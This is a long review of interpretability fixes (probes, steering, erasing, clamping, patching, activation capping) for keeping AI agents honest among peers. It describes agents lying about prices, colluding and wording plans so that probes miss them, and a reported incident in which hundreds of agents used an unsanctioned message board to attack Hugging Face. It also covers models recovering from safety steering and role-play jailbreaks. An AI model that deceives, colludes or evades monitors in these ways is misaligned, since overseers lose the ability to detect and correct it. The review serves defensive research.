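# Can interpretability-based fixes keep aligned AI agents safe among other agents?

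## Reading and editing model internals, and what stable protection would mean

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. An AI agent is a large language model with a task and tools, so some of the text it writes causes actions, such as placing an order, making a payment or running a program. Companies now connect agents in pipelines where one model checks, debates or continues the work of the next, as *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) describes.

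An agent in a multi-agent pipeline may deceive, go along with a false consensus, or collude with other agents against the people it works for. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network between input and output, offers a way to catch or prevent this without relying on the agent's own account. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe two of the field's aims in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*: monitoring models for signs of dangerous cognition and modifying their internal mechanisms. In this report, a fix is any such intervention meant to prevent a harmful behaviour. Researchers usually build a fix on a single model, with prompts they wrote themselves. It is an open question whether the fix still works when the tasks change and other agents push against it. Most of the evidence comes from simulations in 2025 and 2026 with open-weight models, whose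 parameters anyone can download.

### Activations, layers and directions

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, has 28 layers, and each list holds 3,584 numbers. These lists are the model's activations. A layer adds to the list it receives, and the running total (the "residual stream") goes on to the next layer. Kumarappan and Mujoo write the step as

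h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + Attn(h(ℓ)) + MLP(h(ℓ))

where h(ℓ) is the activation vector at layer ℓ, Attn is the attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and MLP is a small network that works on each token separately. Attention is how another agent's message, sitting somewhere earlier in the context, comes to affect the word the model is writing now. And because every layer reads from the same vector and adds to it, a researcher can stop at any layer, inspect or change the vector there, and let the remaining layers run.

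A list of 3,584 numbers is also a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions. Much of the work on fixes assumes that a property such as honesty varies along a line in that space, which researchers call a direction. Take a sales agent whose files put the cost of a part at 80 dollars, and which tells a buyer's agent that the part costs 95. The agent knows the figure, in the thin sense that the figure is in its context and it would repeat it correctly to its owner. To find a direction for this kind of lie, a researcher collects many runs in which the agent misreports a figure and many in which it reports one accurately, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

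w = mean(h in false reports) − mean(h in true reports)

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built a deception direction in this way for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They made two copies of each of 306 true facts, telling the model in one copy that it was an honest assistant and in the other that it was a deceptive one. They cut off the last five words of each fact so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely. The words they measured were identical in both copies, which isolates the effect of the instruction. However, the direction may therefore represent being told to deceive rather than deceiving, and a model can deceive without being told to.

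### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations and returns a score. In its usual linear form the score is

p = σ(w·h + b)

where w·h measures how far the activation lies along the direction, b is a constant and σ squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1. The weights w can be the difference of means above, or the researcher can fit them by logistic regression. On the sales agent, a probe that works would give a high score while the agent writes "95", and the operator could hold the message back.

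Sharkey and colleagues raise two difficulties with probes. First, somebody must define the concept and label examples before training a probe, so it finds only what its builders were already looking for. Second, a probe detects correlation, so it may pick up a trace of dishonesty that plays no part in producing the lie, or something else that accompanied dishonesty in the training examples. Bajwa and Poesio's results are consistent with the second difficulty. Three of their five deception probes separated the two classes perfectly on new examples built like the training data. On role-played scenarios built differently, the best probe scored 0.706 on a scale (AUROC, explained below) where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Bajwa and Poesio add that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had reached 0.964 on the same scenarios with a 70-billion-parameter model, so model size may account for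 much of the drop in score.

### Steering, erasing and clamping

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αw

For the sales agent, w points from true reports to false ones, so a negative α should push the agent towards honesty. The size of α is harder to choose. Bajwa and Poesio scaled their directions so that a coefficient of 1 moves the average honest activation exactly onto the average deceptive one. At a coefficient of 2 in either direction, the text often became incoherent. On the role-played scenarios, a second language model graded the coherence of the replies from 1 to 10, and the score dropped to 2.96 at one extreme and 4.12 at the other.

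They also measured the effect in two ways that often disagreed. In the first, the model answers whether the assistant in a transcript was being deceptive, and the researchers take PD, the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The normalised indirect effect is then

NIE = (PD of steered honest transcripts − PD of honest ones) ÷ (PD of deceptive ones − PD of honest ones)

so that 0 means no change and 1 means that steering closed the whole gap. In the second, the model simply writes a reply and the grader rates how deceptive it is. On the role-played scenarios the strongest deception direction reached an NIE of 0.349, while graded behaviour moved by at most 1.3 points from a baseline of 6.7. Steering had shifted the model's verdict on a transcript much more than its conduct. All of these runs started from well-behaved transcripts, and Bajwa and Poesio say plainly that suppressing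 a behaviour the model is already showing needs its own evaluation.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for making two small Google models bring a given concept into their replies, and prompting outperformed every steering method tested. The concepts were mostly harmless topics and the test had no opponent, so the ranking may not hold for an agent under pressure. A prompt is text in the same context as the peers' messages, so peers can argue against it.

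Erasing removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. With u for the direction scaled to length 1,

h′ = h − (h·u)u

and the edited activation has no component along u. *LEACE* (2023) gives the general condition for edits of the form h′ = Ph + b: a linear probe can recover nothing about the property exactly when the covariance between the edited activations and the property is zero. For a yes-or-no property that covariance is a multiple of the difference of means, so subtracting the component along w is enough. LEACE itself chooses, among the edits that meet the condition, the one that changes the activations least.

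*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds on the data used to fit the eraser but not automatically on new data, and that a nonlinear classifier may still recover the property. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so the model may still use information that no linear probe can find. Erasing removes a distinction but doesn't determine what the sales agent writes without it, so it doesn't push the agent towards 80 dollars.

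Clamping works on features rather than on a single direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a learned dictionary that rewrites an activation as a sum of many features, of which only a few should be active at once. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the procedure: encode the activation into features, set the chosen feature to a constant c, decode the result back into an activation, and optionally add back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. With that last step included, and an ordinary linear decoder, the whole operation reduces to

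h′ = h + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

where zᵢ is the current strength of feature i and dᵢ is its direction in the dictionary. So clamping is steering with a push that adjusts itself. Suppose the sales agent has a feature for misreporting, the operator clamps it to 0, and a persuasive message from another agent drives it from 2 up to 9. The clamp then subtracts 9. A steering vector that the operator had set to subtract 2 would go on subtracting 2. Clamping does nothing, however, about a route to the lie that bypasses the chosen feature.

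### Patching, and what can run in deployment

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the steps. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one relevant respect, runs the model on the first and saves its activations, then runs it on the second and overwrites selected activations with the saved ones:

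h(ℓ) in the second run ← h(ℓ) in the first run

For the sales agent, the first prompt might ask for the cost with no reason to lie, and the second might add a commission for overcharging. If copying the layer-16 activations from the honest run makes the agent write 80, those activations were sufficient to restore the honest answer. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether they were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. When an honest answer depends on two components together, restoring one of them doesn't bring the answer back, but breaking either one removes it. They also warn that a patching result is evidence only about the kind of prompts used in the experiment.

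Probes, steering, erasing and clamping need only the current run and a direction or dictionary prepared in advance, so anyone with access to the model's internals can apply them live. Patching also needs a second, clean run of the same task. *PatchLens* (2026), which aims to explain the method to non-experts, describes it as using two prompts and three passes through the model. The need for a clean run is a bigger obstacle to live use than the extra computation, because an operator who could produce one would already have the honest answer and no reason to patch. Patching is therefore mainly useful for showing where a live fix should act, and *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) calls it a diagnostic technique.

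Finding the place does not guarantee a repair. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested this on a medical task with the same structure as the sales agent's lie, a model whose activations carry the right answer and whose output does not. Qwen 2.5 7B read 400 patient cases, 144 of them dangerous, and flagged 65 of the 144. A linear probe on its activations told dangerous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The two figures measure different things, and the probe had the benefit of doctors' labels, but the gap is wide. Several attempts to close it did little:

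- Steering at the highest strength corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases and spoiled 4 of the 65 correct ones. At a tenth of that strength it corrected 5, and a random direction corrected 7.
- Clamping 20 danger-related features changed no answer at all.
- A version of patching that used the average difference between caught and missed cases, and so needed no second run, corrected 6 and spoiled 6.

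The clamping result is stronger evidence about one dictionary than about the method. Basu and colleagues trained their autoencoder on text from only 400 cases, and it left an average of 1,455 features active per token, which is far from sparse. The steering result is harder to dismiss, and it is a reason to report the damage a fix causes along with the errors it corrects.

### Four kinds of peer pressure

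Peer pressure here means any influence from other agents' messages or actions that pushes an agent towards the behaviour a fix should prevent. There are at least four kinds, and a fix might work against one but not another.

The mildest case is a wrong claim by an honest peer. Another agent on the sales team misreads the file and writes that the part costs 95 dollars, and the first agent repeats it. Nobody intends harm, and the errors follow the pattern of the peers' ordinary mistakes. Experimenters usually script these claims, as Kumarappan and Mujoo did when they had three models argue for a wrong answer chosen in advance. A hostile peer may write the same sentence, but it can also try one argument after another and keep the one that works, so a test with fixed messages will tend to understate the danger.

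An offer to collude appeals to what the agent stands to gain. The buyer's agent might propose that both report 95 and split the difference at their owners' expense. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) studies secret collusion, in which agents coordinate to steer outcomes, suppress information or undermine oversight, and their messages may look innocent. In the remaining kind, an agent deliberately tries to defeat the fix by wording its plans so that a probe's score stays low, or by instructing a peer in how to do so. This can accompany any of the others, and it requires some knowledge of the fix, or at least a suspicion that one exists.

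In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the incident and published a report in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered an unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over it in about five days. Around 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, over 90% quickly joined in, some perhaps only briefly. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the activity as out of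 scope and joined partly from a general inclination to help their "peers". Some recruited others, pressing agents with little budget left to risk failing their own tasks for the good of the group. The investigation had no comparison group without a message board and did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, so the incident did not test any particular fix. But a fix that engineers had tuned on one agent at a time would have had to withstand the influence of hundreds of other agents within hours.

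### Who holds the fix

The seller can steer its own agent but not the buyer's. If only one agent has the fix, it may stay honest while the group still reaches a bad result, because the others outvote or exploit it. If some agents have it, the outcome may depend on how many do and on their positions in the conversation. Putting the fix in every agent is realistic mainly when one operator runs the whole system. This leaves no unprotected peers, but a message that defeats the fix in one copy of a model will probably defeat it in the others.

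With probes, wider coverage also lets an operator combine the scores. Rose, Cullen and colleagues treat detection as a test of "nobody colludes" against "at least one subgroup colludes", without knowing which subgroup. Among n agents there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 subgroups of two or more, or 26 for five agents and 1,013 for ten. The researchers know of no single way to combine the scores that is best for every subgroup size and signal strength, and they doubt that one exists.

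### Stable protection

Three quantities describe how well a fix travels. The harm rate is the share of runs in which the harmful behaviour occurs, and the rest follows from it:

effect = harm rate without the fix − harm rate with the fix

retained share = effect in the new setting ÷ effect in the original setting

residual harm rate = harm rate with the fix in the new setting

In an invented example, a sales agent in the developer's test misreports costs in 40% of runs without the fix and 10% with it, a drop of 30 percentage points. Among new peers, it misreports costs in 50% of runs without the fix and 35% with it, a drop of 15 points. The fix retains half its effect, but harm remains in 35% of runs. Saying that the fix still reduces lying among new peers would be true, but it would badly mislead a buyer who takes the agent at its word.

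The retained share and the residual rate can each mislead on their own. In another invented example, suppose the new peers are unusually well behaved and the fix cuts harm from 12% to 2%. The retained share is then only a third, even though little harm is left, because the fix could have removed at most 12 points. If the new peers behave badly enough, the retained share and the residual rate can both be high. Both calculations need the harm rate without the fix in the new setting, which an experiment cannot provide if it reports only how the protected agents behaved.

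Small samples make the retained share very uncertain. If each rate in the first example came from 100 runs, the 95% margin around the 15-point effect would be about 13.5 points either way. Even if the original 30 points were exact, the retained share could be anywhere from about 5% to 95%.

A fix provides stable protection if it keeps most of its effect and leaves a low rate of harm under both distribution shift and peer pressure. Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in which developers built the fix and those in which it operates. The acceptable rate of harm depends on the stakes, and there is no agreed threshold. Researchers who claim that a fix is stable should also report which kinds of pressure they tested, how many of the agents had the fix, and whether "harm" refers to one agent's conduct or to the outcome for the group.

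### Measuring a monitor

A probe that only flags behaviour changes nothing by itself, so researchers usually report how well it detects that behaviour. The most common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Bajwa and Poesio describe it as the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen example of the behaviour higher than a randomly chosen example without it. For example, if two harmful messages score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a harmful message with a harmless one. The harmful message scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

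But an operator has to act on single messages, and so needs a threshold. Recall at 1% false alarms is the share of harmful cases a detector catches when its threshold lets 1% of harmless cases raise an alarm. Statisticians call this the power of a test at the 1% level. Even at this rate, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. If agents send 10,000 harmless messages a day and 10 harmful ones, a detector with 60% recall produces 100 false alarms and 6 real ones.

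When the setting changes, recall at a fixed threshold can fall even if AUROC does not. Suppose harmful messages typically score 0.8 and the operator has set the alarm at 0.6. If new peers lower every message's score by 0.25, the order of the scores stays the same, and so does the AUROC, but the typical harmful message now scores 0.55 and doesn't trigger the alarm. Rose, Cullen and colleagues cite a follow-up study in which something similar happened after colluding agents learned that they were being observed. The ranking largely held, but recall at the fixed threshold could drop sharply. The operator can move the threshold, but needs harmless examples from the new setting to calibrate it.

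If the operator blocks every run that the monitor flags, this multiplies the harm rate by (1 − recall). The invented sales agent's fall from 40% to 10% would correspond to a recall of 75%, and its fall from 50% to 35% among new peers would correspond to a recall of 30%.

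## Arguments that a repaired mechanism will or will not hold

Patching can show which part of a model gives rise to a harmful behaviour, and steering or fine-tuning can then change that part. In *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht (2025) propose doing this for harms that agents pass to one another. Theirs is a position paper without experiments, so only argument supports the proposal.

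### The proposal

Lee and colleagues start from the finding that models which behave well alone may behave badly in groups. Their two main examples are "toxic agreement", in which agents reinforce each other's harmful statements by mirroring them, and groupthink, in which pressure to conform produces a consensus that the evidence doesn't support.

An invented scenario illustrates toxic agreement. Two agents discuss whether to exclude "Group X" from a forum and persuade each other to do so. In the scenario, researchers trace this agreement to an attention head, one of several parallel units in an attention step, that copies the other agent's last harmful word. They then apply a steering vector that weakens the copying in the relevant contexts, and the agents no longer decide to exclude the group.

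To get there in practice, researchers would first measure the behaviour of single agents, of their exchanges and of the whole system. They would use patching to find the responsible components and record the evidence, some testable predictions and the best place to intervene. The repair then takes four steps:

1. Select the smallest component that accounts for the behaviour.
2. Steer at that layer, to check that changing the component changes the behaviour.
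3. Fine-tune only the components that pass this check, for example with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of new ones.
4. Stress-test the result, including how well it combines with other repairs.

If agent B amplifies what agent A writes, the repair goes into B's amplifying heads, or into both agents.

Lee and colleagues expect such a repair to generalise better than a prompt for two reasons. First, a prompt is part of the input and may have no effect on the output, whereas steering changes the internal values from which the model computes its output. Second, a developer who adjusts prompts until the tests pass doesn't learn why the failure occurred, and so cannot predict when it will return. A repair aimed at the cause should work wherever the same cause operates. They cite Karvonen and Marks (2025), in which prompts against bias stopped working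 once the researchers added more context.

This better supports the claim that prompts are fragile than the claim that edits are robust. A model cannot ignore a change to its activations, but the change affects the harmful output only if that output depends on those activations, and it must still depend on them in the new setting. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that steering vectors built from one dataset often work less well on related tasks, which suggests that they capture surface patterns.

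A result on single models is more encouraging. An attention head selects which earlier tokens to read and what information to carry forward from them. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, steered models' refusal of requests and found that freezing every head's selection of tokens reduced steering's effect by only 8.83%. Steering worked mostly by changing what information the heads carried forward. If that also holds for harmful copying, a steered agent would still read its peer's messages but carry different information forward from them, so it could still cooperate.

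Lee and colleagues present no test of the four steps together on interacting agents. They list as an open question whether findings about mechanisms carry over to other multi-agent designs, tasks and deployments.

### Other routes to the same behaviour

Researchers identify a component by testing it on a particular set of prompts. The model may contain other components that can do the same job, and a new task or a new peer may activate them. The repair would then remove the behaviour only in the cases the researchers tested. Barez and colleagues argue that a circuit, a set of components that together produce a behaviour, may be sufficient on the test examples yet leave out redundant pathways.

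*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, and it has to supply the name "Mary". Three attention heads contribute much of this ability. With all heads intact, the model favors the right name over the wrong one by a margin of 2.57. Removing the three heads changes the margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Editing only the three original heads would therefore have achieved very little.

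Gong and colleagues also prove that a backup can be completely dormant. While the original heads are in place, measuring one component at a time cannot distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant component, so more careful study of the unrepaired model would not always reveal it.

The best reply is to look for backups after making the repair. For each remaining component u, Gong and colleagues compute

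growth(u) = E(removing u once S is gone) − E(removing u while S is present)

where S is the set of components already removed and E measures how much the model's output changes. A backup has a small effect while S is present and a large one afterwards. This score separated the eight backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the score does depend on which heads are missing. It is still an imperfect guide. There were only 8 backups among 141 candidates, and the average precision was 0.557, so an engineer working down the list would also meet irrelevant heads.

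Not every behaviour has a compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing the circuit that four models used to represent whether something is alive, and then searching for replacements. The search found almost no compact backup in any of the models, but it does not rule out one spread over many components. There is some evidence of that kind of redundancy in another model. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained a ten-layer model on number sequences and found that it could often continue a sequence correctly even when some of the numbers were corrupted. Removing all eight attention heads in any one layer made little difference on average.

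To find out whether a given fix holds, researchers would expose the repaired agent to new peers and, wherever the harm returned, search for its cause again. If components that previously had no effect now cause the harm, the repair has to cover them too. If the repaired component still causes it, the repair was too weak.

### Compensation and recovery

A repair may also fail in the setting engineers built it for, if the rest of the model compensates for the edit. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the score of the model's preferred next token. When they edited a middle layer, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score, partly because another attention layer took over and partly because late MLP layers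 that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads, ordinary text and several model families. They measured

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the score, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up for three fifths of the loss. In their experiments, the repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the original loss. Possibly 30% of the repair came from normalisation, a step that rescales the activations before the model uses them. Removing a head tends to shrink the activation vector, and the rescaling then enlarges what is left, which compensates for some of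 the loss without any backup component.

Both studies removed components, but models can sometimes also recover from steering, which shifts their activations instead. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, gave five models 38 requests for explanations while steering them towards unrelated subjects. Llama-3.3-70B, asked about probability and steered towards body positions, began with standing and sitting, said it had made a mistake, and then explained probability fairly well, all while the steering stayed on. Such recoveries made up 3.8% of this model's 4,877 steered answers and less than 1% in each of the four smaller models. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it leaves out any answers that returned to the subject without one.

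The off-topic text seems to trigger the restart. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the beginning of a steered answer to an unsteered copy of the model, it restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% when the model was steered. The improvement after a restart is harder to explain, because having relevant text to continue accounts for only about half of it. With steering on, continuations scored 8.7 without any preceding text, 54.5 after the model's own correction, and 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage of the same length as the correction.

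In defence of steering, recovery was rare even though the steering in these tests produced obvious nonsense. An agent steered towards honesty writes "80 dollars", which gives it no reason to correct itself. However, telling Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. In a group, a peer trying to make the sales agent misreport could try a similar instruction, such as to recheck its last figure and return to the agreed price. McKenzie and colleagues did not test this. They warn that recovery could undermine safety steering, since a model cannot distinguish helpful steering from hostile steering, but they leave the question open.

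A direct test would be to steer agents towards honesty at constant strength and count how often they start out honest and then return to misreporting, once with neutral peers and once with peers that urge them to reconsider. If agents relapse among neutral peers, and unsteered copies don't make the same switch, the model is recovering from the steering on its own. If they relapse only when urged, the fix is vulnerable to peer pressure. An operator could steer harder in either case, but that has a drawback.

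### Damage to other properties

The directions for different properties are rarely at right angles to each other, so a push along one usually moves the activation along others. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define the resulting damage as

damage = average over f of (f·(x − h))²

where h is the original activation, x the steered one and f ranges over the directions of all the properties that should stay the same. If an honesty direction overlaps by 0.3 with a direction for caution, a push of length 2 shifts caution by 0.6 and adds 0.36 to the sum before averaging. Nobody can list every such direction, so in practice the researchers estimate the damage from how activations vary on ordinary text. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, higher damage went with lower accuracy on all six benchmarks, with correlations stronger than −0.9.

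Steering can substantially impair a model's other abilities. On Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, adding a vector strongly enough to make the model comply with harmful requests in 30% to 40% of cases reduced its performance on unrelated tasks by 10% to 20%. This experiment steered a single model away from safety, so it doesn't show how much an honesty fix would reduce performance.

Nguyen and colleagues also propose a remedy, COAST, which keeps the length of the activation vector fixed, sets how closely it should align with the target direction, and chooses the least damaging vector that meets both conditions. At the same success rate, it was up to 20% more accurate than simple addition. Much of this gain probably comes from preserving the length, because simply rotating the vector towards the target, which also preserves its length, did almost as well. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, COAST averaged 54.8%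 success and 60.4% accuracy, compared with 52.7% and 60.1% for simple rotation. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, rotation scored slightly higher on both.

The benchmarks covered knowledge and reasoning, but for agents in a group it matters at least as much whether they still accept a correct objection. Weakening the heads that copy a peer's harmful claims might also weaken the use of a peer's good advice, so experiments with wrong peers need some correct ones for comparison. The deciding test is how much other abilities, including this one, decline at a fixed reduction in harm. If better steering methods bring that loss close to zero, the objection to the repair fails. If some loss remains whichever steering vector engineers choose, the harmful and useful behaviours probably share the same mechanism.

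### Harm among sound agents

Suppose one supplier tells three purchasing agents that a part will soon run short. Each agent truthfully passes this on to the other two and treats their messages as independent confirmation, so the group buys far too much at a high price. A deception probe or honesty steering would not help here, because no agent has lied.

The general argument is that a fix makes each agent meet a standard of conduct, but the outcome also depends on how the agents' actions combine. If agents that all meet the standard can still produce a harmful outcome together, fixing every agent does not guarantee a safe group. Jones and colleagues (2024) demonstrated something close to this with two models. They gave the complex but harmless parts of a task to a strong, well-guarded model and the simple but malicious parts to a weaker one. Together the models produced vulnerable code, and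 neither needed a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training). A fix in the strong model would have had little to correct, because its share of the work was harmless.

Lee and colleagues have a good answer to part of this. Agents affect one another only through what each reads and writes, so every group failure passes through computations inside individual agents. Researchers can therefore fix how an agent responds to its peers, for instance at the step where it counts a repeated claim as new evidence, and can coordinate fixes across agents. This might well work in the purchasing example. But a computation can contribute to a group failure without being faulty. A good agent should read another agent's report and give it some weight, and the error may lie in who reports to whom. Changing the connections between the agents would then be a more natural repair than changing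 their activations.

To separate these possibilities, researchers can put the fix in every agent, confirm that each agent meets its own standard, and then measure the group's outcome. If harm persists, either the standard is incomplete or the fault lies in how the agents are arranged. Changing the arrangement while leaving the agents unchanged would help to tell which. Work on steered agents in converging groups has begun to measure this kind of group failure.

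### Changes beneath the fix

A fix depends on the structures that researchers found inside a model staying much the same and continuing to reliably predict how the system will behave. Both assumptions weaken as the system changes. Developers may give a model new tools or a memory, replace its architecture, or eventually let it modify itself. Training against a monitored mechanism may also lead a model to reach the same result through a different internal mechanism.

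The simplest of these changes, giving an agent a new tool, is already routine. Suppose the sales agent used to read the true cost and decide what to tell the buyer, and a probe monitored that decision. Its owner then adds a pricing tool that returns $95, and the agent passes the figure on without reading the true cost. The buyer gets the same false cost, but the tool now produces it, so the probe's score stays low and nothing alerts the operator. Barez and colleagues call this silent failure, as when a steering vector stops working without raising an error. They also say that an edit's effects are harder to trace in newer architectures, where each layer sends an activation to a few of many small networks. An edit at one layer can change which of these networks run later.

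However, researchers can update fixes when models change. Barez and colleagues note that others have adapted steering vectors and several related tools, with varying success, to models built quite differently from today's standard design. A developer usually knows when it replaces a model, and can rebuild the direction the fix uses and test it again before release. Behavioural tests also go out of date, so change alone is no reason to prefer them to interpretability-based fixes. This argument is weaker for agents that write to their own memory or acquire tools while running, because their situation changes between releases.

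Researchers could tell how serious the problem is by leaving the fix alone, changing one part of the system at a time, and measuring how much of the fix's effect remains. Where the effect drops, they would rebuild the fix with examples from the changed system. If that restores the effect, the operator will have to keep rebuilding the fix and needs to know how often. If it doesn't, the behaviour may have moved out of the model's activations, as with the pricing tool, and the operator has to monitor the tool instead.

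## Single-model fixes in long conversations and live traffic

Even if developers don't change an agent's model or tools, after twenty exchanges the model is reading text unlike what the engineers had when they built the fix. A fix that fails in a conversation with one user and no hostile peers is unlikely to work in a group of agents.

### Steering vectors in new settings

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that many steering vectors worked well on new prompts, but that those for several concepts failed after reasonable changes to the prompt. A later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), notes that steering in their experiments moved a significant share of inputs in the wrong direction, and that vectors generalised best where the model already behaved as intended without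 them. Steering may therefore be least reliable when a model is not already behaving as intended, which is when an operator needs it most.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts from the AxBench test over 20-turn conversations, and measured the share of replies that were fluent and expressed the concept. With one standard method, which adds a fixed vector, the share fell from 36% to 10% because the model got stuck repeating itself. With a system prompt asking for the same concept, it fell from 91% to 71%. The researchers had tuned every steering method on the first turn only, so the result shows what an operator could expect after testing a fix on short exchanges.

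The repetition probably builds up because a steered model keeps reading its own steered output. Some methods avoid this build-up. The method proposed in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* had overtaken the system prompt by turn 20. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports no build-up in two larger models for methods that take into account where the activation already lies along the steering direction. This suggests that part of the problem is steering equally hard at every token, even where it isn't needed.

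### The Assistant Axis

Developers train chat models to play one character, a helpful assistant, but the models can play many others. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that measures how far a model has moved away from the assistant character. They used three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

They began with 275 roles, from editor to ghost. For each role they wrote five instructions and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers. A second language model judged whether each answer really played the role, and the researchers discarded those that did not. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role, and did the same for answers the model gave as itself. The axis is the difference

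v = mean(h as the default assistant) − mean(h across fully played roles)

The method is the same as for a deception direction, but uses many characters instead of false reports. Roles such as consultant and analyst lie near the assistant end, while ghost and hermit lie near the other. When the researchers instead looked for the direction along which the role vectors varied most, without specifying which end was the assistant, they found one similar to the first in all three models.

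Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 played the user in a test of how conversations move a model along the axis. Each held conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, personal problems and the nature of AI, with 100 conversations per subject. The simulated users made no attempt to break the target models. The targets mostly stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or text, but moved away from it when the user confided emotional troubles or pressed them to reflect on their own nature.

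Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position on the axis depends mostly on the user's latest message and much less on where the model was before, although the latest message itself depends on the conversation so far. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. The model can also recover from drift. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information and gave unethical advice, but returned to its normal range after a series of ordinary how-to questions. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

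Models tend to give more harmful answers the farther they are from the assistant end of the axis, but the two are only loosely related. The researchers used 2,750 different openings to put a model at different points on the axis and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The correlation between position and the rate of harmful answers had a magnitude between 0.39 and 0.52. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Farther out, the rate depended on the character. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon was more harmful. An alarm based on this axis alone would therefore also go off during much harmless role-play.

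### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues turned the axis into a fix by setting a floor under the model's position:

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here τ is the floor and v has length 1. If τ is 5 and an activation's position along the axis is 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the position to 5. Capping is one-sided clamping, since it changes the activation only when its position is below the floor.

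The researchers set the floor at the 25th percentile of positions across 912,000 sampled answers and applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The floor lies close to the assistant's average, so a fair number of ordinary replies probably fall just below it and get a small push. Anthropic, the AI company where several of the researchers work, therefore slightly overstates how selective the method is when its summary says the method intervenes only when activations leave their normal range.

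The main test used 1,100 jailbreaks that told the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Without capping, such jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across the three models. The best settings for Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers by nearly 60% according to the paper, or roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. Scores on four benchmarks, covering instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, did not fall overall, and some settings raised them slightly.

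The effect is large and the side effects are small, but many harmful answers remain. If the uncapped rates for Qwen and Llama were within the range above, a 60% reduction would still leave harmful answers to about 26% to 35% of these prompts. The researchers also chose the layers and the floor by comparing results on the same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so the figures are for the best setting they found, and the reduction may be somewhat smaller on new attacks.

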